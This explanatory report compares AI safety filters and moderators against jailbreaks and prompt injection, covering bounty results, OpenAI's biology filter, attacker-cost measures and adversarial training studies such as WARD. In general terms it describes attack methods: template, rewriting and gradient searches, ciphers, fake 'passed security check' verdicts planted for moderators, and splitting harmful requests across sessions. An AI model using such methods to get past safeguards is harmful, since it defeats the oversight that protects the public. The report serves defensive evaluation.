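The paper's other measures are also based on too little data. A universal jailbreak had to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail. No one in the bounty program found one for the production-grade system, while the last-generation system had four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

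Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production-grade system had the longest minimum time to find a break, at 30 hours. But that system was broken only once, while the minimum for the last generation is the fastest of 13 breaks. The fastest of 13 breaks will usually take less time than a single break, even if the two systems are equally hard to break. The two-stage cascade's breaks took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the production-grade system's only break.

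### What changed between the tests

The four systems also faced different tests. They guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue in comparing the first two systems that this matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the filters. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. They also gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria and stopped charging credits for queries.

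Larger rewards and practice questions should help the attackers, which makes the cascades' low rates more impressive. But free queries may lower the rates even if the filter is no better, because people who don't have to ration their queries may send more of them for every break they find. Lower rewards for partial success may also have discouraged people from reporting attacks that got six or seven questions answered, which still count as high-risk breaks.

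The query counts include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because the team wanted to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. Whether a person's queries count therefore depends partly on the filter under test. One skilled person may also find several related breaks, in which case the breaks aren't independent and the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

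The bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program can therefore find no universal jailbreak even when one exists. The production-grade system's clean record is based on about a third as many queries.

The production-grade system is unlikely to be far worse than the others. The upper end of its interval is about one and a half times the rate observed for the last generation, and about three times the rate for the two-stage cascade. An operator can reasonably conclude that the cheapest design lost little robustness against paid human attackers, but would need more data to conclude that it gained any.

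### OpenAI's two-tier biology filter

A first stage can also sort exchanges by subject instead of by how suspicious they look. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that decides only whether a text is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model classifies the text against a list of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The filter runs on all traffic of the GPT-5 reasoning models and checks users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

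| Stage | What it has to recognize | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons work and risky dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

These figures come from OpenAI's tests of the same filter for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and OpenAI did not repeat the tests for GPT-5. Multiplying them gives the cascade a recall of about 80% (0.960 × 0.838), but this isn't a good estimate of the share of attacks the filter stops. The reasoning monitor's test was deliberately difficult, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor's recall on ordinary attacks may be higher. The topic classifier's 96% covers biology conversations in general, most of them undisguised, so its recall on attacks may be lower.

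About a quarter of the conversations that the topic classifier flagged in the test were not about biology. On a live service, these mistakes waste computation but don't block anyone. More than a third of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong, and those mistakes can block legitimate work. OpenAI writes that it prioritized recall and accepted that the filter would sometimes prevent safe uses.

Recognizing a subject is easier than recognizing bad intent, so a small classifier can do it well. A persuasive cover story does not change a topic classifier's result if the text is still clearly about biology. The attacker has to hide the subject, for example with a cipher, and many such disguises also make the guarded model's answers worse. Anthropic's first stages look for jailbreak attempts, which is harder but lets them pass most innocent questions about biology.

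When the first stage sorts by subject, the escalation rate can't fall below the share of traffic on that subject. This is no problem for a general chatbot, where most people ask about other things, but a company that serves biologists would escalate nearly everything and pay for both stages. Sorting by subject also works less well for cybersecurity, because many ordinary programming questions involve the same subject as attacks.

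OpenAI reports several rounds of red-teaming for GPT-5. In one round, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for developing a weapon, and the reasoning monitor would have blocked all three. In another round, red-teamers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good reports. OpenAI examined 60 examples from these reports and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't really harmful.

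These results show that the monitor recognizes attacks that got past the model's own training. They are weaker evidence of how it handles adaptive attackers, who would change an attack after the monitor blocked it. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test, with early access to the filter, information about its design, and the monitor's written reasoning. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor caught most of these, but one got past every layer. OpenAI said it was fixing the weakness and that developing the attack on the live service would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban.

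The research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the system with less success. It found one possible way past all the layers, but using it made the answers much worse. The difference between this result and the institute's suggests that an attacker's knowledge of the filter may matter a great deal, although the two teams probably also differed in skill and time.

### Designs in use in 2026

OpenAI has since added a stage that resembles Anthropic's probe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which OpenAI first used with two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If the guarded model's activations suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses its output to the user while a separate check determines what to do.

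Without the pause, the user could keep reading harmful text while the slower check runs. If the classifier flags an honest user's answer, the check takes extra computation and the user has to wait briefly, but they still get the answer if the check clears it.

The activation classifiers work alongside OpenAI's layered monitoring for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which escalates higher-risk cyber content for deeper review. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company introduced the classifiers to detect cyber abuse and also improved its filters' coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. Both companies therefore use a similar design, in which they check the activations with little compute to determine when a more resource-intensive check is necessary.

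OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the most prominent robustness figures for Astra, but they measure the models' own refusals, which improved through better training, rather than the performance of cascades. More refusals by the model leave fewer attacks that the filters have to catch, but the figures don't show how many of those the filters would stop.

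OpenAI also considers attacks that no single exchange reveals. A user can divide a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. Even a good first stage will find nothing to escalate if it judges one conversation at a time. OpenAI therefore gives its monitors more context than usual for accounts it considers high-risk, and has the model refuse a wider range of requests from them. This is also escalation, but of users instead of messages. It keeps the cost down because few accounts receive the extra scrutiny, but it works only if the user's earlier activity has already raised suspicion.

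## The case that no filter holds and the aim is to raise the attacker's cost

Skilled people have broken both Anthropic's cheapest cascade and OpenAI's two-tier filter at least once. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that any fixed filter, however large, will fail in the same way. If he is right, an operator has to choose a moderator by how much time and money each design makes an attacker spend.

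### What Vassilev's proof covers

Vassilev defines guardrails broadly, to include the cleaning of training data, checks on the model itself, programs that screen prompts and answers, and protections on the servers. He represents all of them as a checker, a procedure that receives a statement with a proposed proof and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. The checker can have any finite number of rules. A moderator as large as the guarded model is still a finite program, so it fits this definition, as does a short list of banned words.

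The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement that no program of n bits or fewer prints a given forbidden prompt, where n is a chosen number. Fewer than 2^(n+1) programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

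Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program is the same for every n except for the number n itself, which takes about log2 n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits prints a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt.

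Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't confirm a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. The proof also takes its prompts from the set that, by Vassilev's definition, the policy already blocks. The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks everything, which lets no attack through. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeats Vassilev's conclusion and reports that the journal IEEE Security & Privacy has published the proof.

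A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens, and Vassilev points out that no organization has the resources to test every prompt that modern systems accept.

His informal argument is more persuasive. A filter has finitely many rules, but people can word a request in unlimited ways, and many requests are ambiguous. Someone who asks how people break bank encryption may be interested in history, studying cryptography or planning a theft, and the words alone may not show which.

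Test results also support his conclusion better than the theorem does. Nasr and colleagues found that most published defenses failed once the attacker adapted to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

### Why the existence of a break doesn't settle how hard it is to find

Suppose one in a thousand of the prompts an attacker might try gets past one filter, and one in a trillion gets past another. An attacker who tries one random prompt per second will need about 17 minutes on average to beat the first filter and about 32,000 years to beat the second. The first filter is useless, but the second is still useful even though some prompts can get past it.

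Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt, and that a prompt that beats the old rules may fail against new ones. According to Help Net Security, he wants operators to keep updating their guardrails and to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

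Security engineers judge a lock or a cipher by how much effort it takes to break. Judging filters the same way requires a measure of effort, and researchers have tried computation, expert hours and money.

### Computation as a measure of effort

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations that an attack needs. They argue that an ordinary attack success rate rates a model that fails on the first attempt as no less safe than one that fails on the tenth. For each attack, they recorded how the share of successful attempts grew with the computation used, and the average computation per prompt at which half of the attempts had succeeded.

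The experiments compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes under three kinds of attack, each with up to ten steps. The template attack disguises the prompt using ready-made templates. In the rewriting attack, a second language model revises the prompt after each failure. The gradient attack uses the target model's internals to search for text that makes it less likely to refuse. The table lists compute in trillions of operations.

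| Attack | Cost at 0.5 billion parameters | Cost at 7 billion | Increase | Final success rate, small and large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% and 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% and 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% and 94% |

The larger model clearly resisted the gradient attack better, but an attacker can choose the cheapest attack that works, which was the template attack at both sizes. The larger model raised the cost of that attack 2.8-fold, and nearly every attempt still eventually succeeded.

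Even these increases overstate how much harder the attacker has to work. Each step includes running the target, and the larger target has about 15 times as many parameters, so size alone could increase the compute needed for the gradient attack up to 15-fold, even if the attack took no more steps. When a company runs the target on its own servers, the company does that computation. The attacker's fees, time and risk of a ban depend mainly on the number of attempts.

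Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models that answer questions and refuse harmful ones themselves, not moderators, so their results may not carry over. But the same accounting problem would arise with moderators. Replacing a small moderator with a large one always costs the operator more, but it raises the attacker's costs only if the large one takes more attempts to beat.

Training affected the compute needed for the template attack more than model size did. Against an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training, the attack needed 9.2 trillion operations. After a first round of training on example answers, it needed 52.4 trillion, but two further rounds lowered this to 25.7 trillion. The 5.7-fold rise after the first round is twice the increase from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen models, although a model with no safety training is easy to attack to begin with.

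Better protection against one attack can come with weaker protection against another. The template attack needed slightly more computation against a 4-billion-parameter model with extra safety training than against the ordinary version, 24.5 trillion operations compared with 21.2 trillion. But the gradient attack's final success rate was 67% against the model with extra training, up from 36% against the ordinary version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the text a gradient search produces.

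An attacker can avoid some of the cost by preparing the attack on a different model. Text optimized against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on a newer 8-billion-parameter model in 15% of cases. More computation didn't raise this rate much, which limits the saving. Even so, an operator can't assume that an attacker has to make every failed attempt against the real service.

### Expert hours

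AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

The two figures measure different tasks. For the first system, the experts found and applied an attack that was already public; for the second, they had to develop a new one. Some of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from blocking a known attack. If no public attack had worked on the first system, developing a new one could also have taken hours. The comparison also covers only two systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

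The time needed to break a model also varies widely by subject. According to Davies, one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company can therefore report a large improvement on the subject it has defended most while the rest of the system stays easy to break. Some recent models took about 30 minutes to break, while other companies' models took about five hours.

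AISI attributes the improvement to the companies' investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers, and doubts that it came from the models getting smarter. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This result concerns the capability of the guarded model, so a moderator's capability may still matter. AISI also warns that attackers can exploit a monitor weaker than the model it guards.

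AISI's later results don't continue the upward trend, but they concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Penligent, a security vendor, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. Biology is among the best-defended subjects, so these times can't show whether safeguards in general became weaker. They also aren't directly comparable with the longer times from Anthropic's bounty program.

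### The price of a universal jailbreak

An attacker without expert skills can buy many automated attempts instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of doing so. The team at FAR.AI collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and used software to combine them at random. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains covering weapons and cyberattacks.

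Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker would therefore need to try about 16 combinations on average to find a universal one for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. The team estimated that this would cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

If 1,000 attempts against a model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For models with this result, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's cost, which it puts at more than $14,000.

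A skilled attacker needs far fewer attempts. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 of 500 against Gemini. These rates were about 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini as without expert selection, though an attacker would also need the expertise.

The $14,000 bound applies only to this kind of search, and Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Ten hours of work by an expert charging $200 an hour would cost $2,000, well below the bound. The comparison is not exact, because AISI's successes came before launch and OpenAI then strengthened the model, but a high price for random search doesn't guarantee a high price for adaptive attacks.

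Timm and colleagues tested whole systems, so their results also don't isolate the effect of the moderators. They recommend adding filters on prompts, reasoning and answers, including filters that read the model's activations. That recommendation fits the view that layers of defense make attacks harder, but it doesn't show what a larger moderator would add.

### Reuse and patching

Even an expensive way past a filter can be cheap per use. If finding one costs F and the attacker gets k answers from it, each answer costs F/k plus the usual fee for the query. Seven hours of work at $150 an hour costs $1,050, which is a high price for one answer but comes to $2.10 each over 500 answers. The attacker can also share the method with others, who pay nothing to find it.

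Patching limits how many answers an attacker gets from each break. Suppose the attacker needs 500 answers and can ask 20 questions a day without attracting attention, so the project takes 25 days. If the operator closes the break at the end of each day, the attacker needs 25 breaks. If each new one takes another seven hours to find, the attacker's total cost rises from $1,050 to $26,250.

But attackers may not have to start again each time. If they can make a small change to the old break in ten minutes, each replacement costs $25, and the 24 replacements raise the total only to $1,650. How much a patch adds to the attacker's cost depends on whether it blocks one prompt or the whole method behind it.

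Recent tests suggest that many patches block too little. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted published attacks instead of copying them. The underlying methods often still worked. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported on GPT-5.6, according to Penligent, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. After the six-hour break of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version, so that case doesn't show how much harder the updates made the next break.

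A company can patch only the breaks it knows about. An attacker who keeps a method private and uses it sparingly may benefit from it for a long time, which is one reason to pay outsiders to report breaks. Operators of hosted services can change the safeguards for everyone at once. AISI points out that developers can't do this after releasing a model's weights, because users run their own copies and can switch off any separate monitor.

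Small moderators are easier to retrain than large ones. Because patching is important, this may be an advantage, and static benchmarks don't measure it. But if a small moderator misses an attack because it can't interpret the request, training it on more examples may teach it to recognize that one disguise without helping much with the next.

### Rating breaks by harm and ease

The number of breaks and the time they took don't measure how much each one helps an attacker. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyberattacks. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the forum will test this first version on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* adds that the forum advises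 against relying on the draft in the meantime.

The framework gives each successful jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person must guide each use | A novice can run it with little effort |
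| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. They add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. A method that anyone can find and use therefore doesn't rate highly if it provides nothing new. Tom's Hardware gives the example of help flooding a website with traffic, a service criminals can already buy.

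A jailbreak adds less capability as other tools improve. Anthropic gave an example in a similar draft scale, published in July 2026. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability, would have rated highly in December 2021, when the flaw was unknown. It would rate zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

A moving baseline also makes the value of one company's filter depend on its competitors. If an attacker can get equally good help from a model that costs $58 to break, strengthening the filter on a better-defended model prevents little harm. A strong filter matters most when the model it guards can do something that less well-defended models can't.

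Anthropic's draft also allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's rating if it has no near-term fix, for example because it exploits a basic ability of the model. By that standard, a cipher that a small moderator can't read could deserve a higher rating than the effort of finding it alone would suggest, since blocking that cipher wouldn't help the moderator read others.

These scales would improve tests that count every break equally, because a filter that fails ten times on minor requests may be safer than one that fails once on a serious attack. They are less suited to measuring the attacker's cost. The forum's discovery score has only four levels, so it can't distinguish small differences in effort. It can also change when the filter hasn't, because a break that took an expert months to find becomes easy to discover once someone publishes it.

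## Whether size or adversarial training makes a classifier robust

An operator who wants a moderation model that is harder to fool can switch to a larger one or train its current one on attacks. Comparing released models doesn't show which works better, because they usually differ in both size and training data. A few research teams have run more controlled experiments that vary mainly the size or mainly the training.

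### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested classifiers whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. They started from Pythia, a family of ten open language models trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The team also tested several sizes of Qwen2.5, a newer family.

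The classifiers were tested on six tasks: recognizing spam, judging whether film reviews were positive, checking whether two passwords matched, saying which of two words was longer, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. Only the last comes close to moderation, and it was one of the hardest, with no classifier getting 75% of the cases right. Spam was easy for classifiers of every size. To exclude mistakes the classifiers made without being attacked, Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was right before it and wrong after it.

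The attacks add a short string, mostly gibberish, to the input. The strongest is the gradient attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues also used, which needs access to the classifier's internals. Attackers don't have that access to a hosted moderator, so this test is harsher than what most services face, but it is realistic for an open moderator that anyone can download.

Without adversarial training, size made classifiers more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Size mattered less among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, giving some protection on film reviews and harmlessness but none on spam.

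Size had a steadier effect on models that answer questions and refuse harmful ones. Each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. But these models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it, in which case this result also depends on training.

### Adding attacks to the training data

The team then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round, a program attacked 200 training examples, using the current classifier, and added the results to a growing pool. The classifier then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data. The next round's attacks targeted the updated classifier, so they exploited its remaining weaknesses.

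On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. In contrast, McDonald and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than small ones to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, and they used more in total. Large classifiers that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not grow.

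The comparison by rounds isn't quite fair, because attacks got stronger during training, and they did so faster for large classifiers. Attacks started at 8 search steps and ended at 64 for every classifier, but the largest trained for only 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. In the fifth round, the largest classifier was therefore training on 64-step attacks, and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. Large classifiers seem to learn from fewer examples, but this may be partly because they got harder examples earlier.

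### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender gains when both have more computing power. For each size of Pythia spam classifier, they estimated how much computation the attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how this amount rises with further adversarial training. At every size they studied, doubling the adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides increase their computation at the same rate.

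Suppose, for example, that doubling the training means an attacker needs 1.4 times as much computing power to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles their computing power has about 40% more than they need for that rate, so more attacks get through.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the classifiers grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, large enough classifiers with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. But this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested, and the attacker's advantage was greater when the attack differed from the one used in training.

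Comparing doublings of compute also leaves out how often each side has to use that compute. In one example from the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of the compute for the classifier's pretraining (its long initial training on general text) succeeded half of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The adversarial training used as much compute as ten attacks, but the operator did it only once, while the attacker has to search again for every email. An attacker who found one string that works on many emails wouldn't have to repeat the search, but the team fitted each attack to a single text and so didn't measure how often such strings exist.

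### The cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness

An operator may care less about this race than about the resources needed for a given level of protection. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calculated those resources from Howe and colleagues' published data. Canale registered the method, code and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives a striking answer.

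The main analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, which had to hold at the next measurement too, without a loss of more than two percentage points in ordinary accuracy. The cost B is all the computation used for adversarial training up to that point, including the search for attacks. Canale fitted the formula

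B = c × N^α

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. An exponent α of 1 would mean that the cost grows in proportion to the classifier's size. All 16 runs reached the target, and the estimate of α was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

The largest of these classifiers has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. With an exponent of 0.60, it needs 340^0.60, or about 33, times as much compute for adversarial training to reach the target. Its pretraining took about 340 times as much compute, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. Adversarial training to the target therefore took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest classifier and 0.03% for the largest.

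Canale classifies this as a case where scaling helps, meaning that the computation needed to reach the target grows more slowly than the model. This classification is useful to a company that pretrains its own models and sets aside a fixed share of the budget for safety. An operator choosing a moderator would read the same numbers differently, because the smallest classifier reached the same target as the largest with about a thirtieth of the computation, and someone who downloads a free pretrained model doesn't pay for the pretraining.

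The pattern was similar on three other tasks. The last column gives the increase in cost for a classifier ten times larger, calculated from the exponent.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

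The smallest classifier is missing from the film-review and word-length results because it couldn't do those tasks well enough even before any attack, so the efficiency of small classifiers is useful only on tasks they can do.

Adversarial training also takes little compute compared with running a moderator. Pretraining takes about 6N operations per token, so 0.3% of the compute for 300 billion tokens is 5.4 billion × N operations. At 2N operations per token, the smallest classifier uses that much to read 2.7 billion tokens, or 2.7 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. The largest classifier matches the compute of its adversarial training after 270,000 exchanges. A service with a million exchanges a day would pass either figure within three days. After that, total compute depends mostly on the classifier's size, and the largest classifier uses 340 times as much per exchange as the smallest.

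In these data, larger classifiers have the clear advantage of needing fewer training examples. The number needed to reach the target on spam fell as N^−0.42, so the largest classifier needed about a twelfth as many as the smallest. This matters when examples of an attack are scarce. An operator may have only a few examples of a new jailbreak, and a larger moderator might learn to block it from those.

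Attack strength increased faster for large classifiers, which affects these estimates too. Canale suspects that the slower schedule inflated the compute small classifiers needed and made the exponent too low. If so, a fairer schedule would show small classifiers needing even less compute and would reduce the large ones' advantage in examples. The four smallest sizes shared a schedule, and the exponent among them was 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show much about the size of the bias. The whole interval is below 1, though, so larger classifiers needed fewer examples even on the same schedule.

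The exponent is a poor guide to what a real moderation model would cost. None of the four tasks is moderation, and Canale didn't analyse the harmlessness task. The classifiers faced the same kind of attack in testing as in training, and every test attack used 128 search steps. Attacks succeed more often with more computation, so an attacker who searched for longer would push the success rate back above 10%. The paper is also a single-author preprint that reuses Howe and colleagues' runs, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

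### Attacks that the training left out

All of this assumes that the training includes the right attacks. Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against a much weaker attack, which adds random tokens instead of searching for effective ones. Canale found that none of these classifiers, whatever their size, reached the 10% target against the gradient attack at any point in training. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%.

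Classifiers trained on the gradient attack also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Size made no difference to how well this protection carried over. An operator should therefore train on the strongest attacks it can produce.

Size did matter when the attacker's text appeared in a new position. During training, it always came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, even the largest classifiers had no reliable protection, though the team ran that test only once because it was expensive.

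The size a classifier needs for this also seems to depend on the task. A Qwen2.5 classifier with half a billion parameters coped with the text placed 90% of the way through spam emails, but not when it had to judge which of two conversations was more harmless. Moderation is at least as hard as that comparison, so the success of small spam filters may not carry over to it.

Real moderators also change their verdicts in response to much milder edits. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that three moderators with one or two billion parameters, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, gave inconsistent scores to paraphrases of the same text. Training for consistency made each moderator's scores agree much more closely across paraphrases, as it did for larger moderators. But a moderator can be consistently wrong, and paraphrases that were not chosen to change its verdict are a much easier test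 than an adaptive attack.

### A small moderator trained against attacks on itself

Adversarial training has also worked on a task much closer to real moderation. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a moderator for web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites for a user. It looks for prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a web page, email or comment to make the agent act against the user's wishes. The attack comes from a third party, whereas in a jailbreak it comes from the user. WARD reads the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot, and writes a short explanation before its verdict.

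Cao and colleagues trained two versions of WARD, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, from two small Qwen3.5 models. They began with about 178,000 labelled pages, roughly half of them harmless. They then added 10,500 harmless pages and 10,500 attacks that also target the moderator itself, for example with a note claiming that the page has passed a security check.

The last stage was adversarial training. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote attacks, received WARD's verdict and reasoning, and had up to five attempts at each page. A separate check removed attacks too weak to mislead an agent, and the team then trained WARD on the remaining attacks it had missed. They repeated this cycle three times.

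The table compares WARD with Qwen3.5 models without this training, on pages from websites not in WARD's training data. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Moderator | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 0.8 billion parameters | 73.7% | 36.9% |
| Untrained, 2 billion | 85.2% | 20.2% |
| Untrained, 35 billion (3 billion active) | 85.5% | 13.5% |
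| WARD, 0.8 billion | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| WARD, 2 billion | 99.7% | 1.3% |

The smaller WARD did far better than a model with more than 40 times as many parameters that was not trained for the task. It also had higher recall than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught 92.1% and 97.4% of the attacks. Most of this advantage comes from ordinary training on labelled pages, since the smaller WARD already caught 98.8% before the last two stages of training. Training for the task made a small moderator accurate, but these attacks were static.

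The additional training stages helped when someone attacked the moderator itself. With only the ordinary training, average recall fell to 65.8% for the smaller version and 41.3% for the larger one when a fake verdict was planted in both the page's text and the screenshot. After training on such attacks, both versions had 100% recall, even though the wording of the fake verdict in the test was new to them. The test used only one fake verdict, so this result doesn't guarantee that they would resist others.

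Cao and colleagues then measured what the adversarial stage added. An attacking model had ten attempts at each test case and revised its attack after each failure. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| 2 billion parameters | 21.9% | 3.1% |

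Adversarial training reduced the attacker's success rate by a factor of five for the 0.8-billion-parameter version and seven for the 2-billion-parameter version. The larger version's rate was lower than the smaller one's by a factor of only 1.3 before adversarial training and 1.8 after it. The published percentages fit a test of 160 cases, in which the attacker would have succeeded 46 times against the smaller version and 35 against the larger before the training, and 9 and 5 times after it. With counts this small, the differences between the two sizes could easily be due to chance, but the effect of the training could not.

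This is a weak test of size, since one version is only 2.5 times as large as the other. The attacks also came from the same program and attacking model as in training, though on websites that WARD hadn't seen. WARD may partly have learned how Gemini 3 Flash writes attacks.

That is less likely to be the whole explanation because WARD blocked most attacks in a test outside its training domain. The test used PIArena, a set of prompt injection tasks created by another team. The tasks involve answering questions, summarizing documents and writing code, but no web browsing. A different model, GPT-5.1, wrote the attacks and revised them over several rounds. Across 1,700 cases, the attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the smaller WARD, 3.1% against the larger one, and between 46% and 92% against other moderators.

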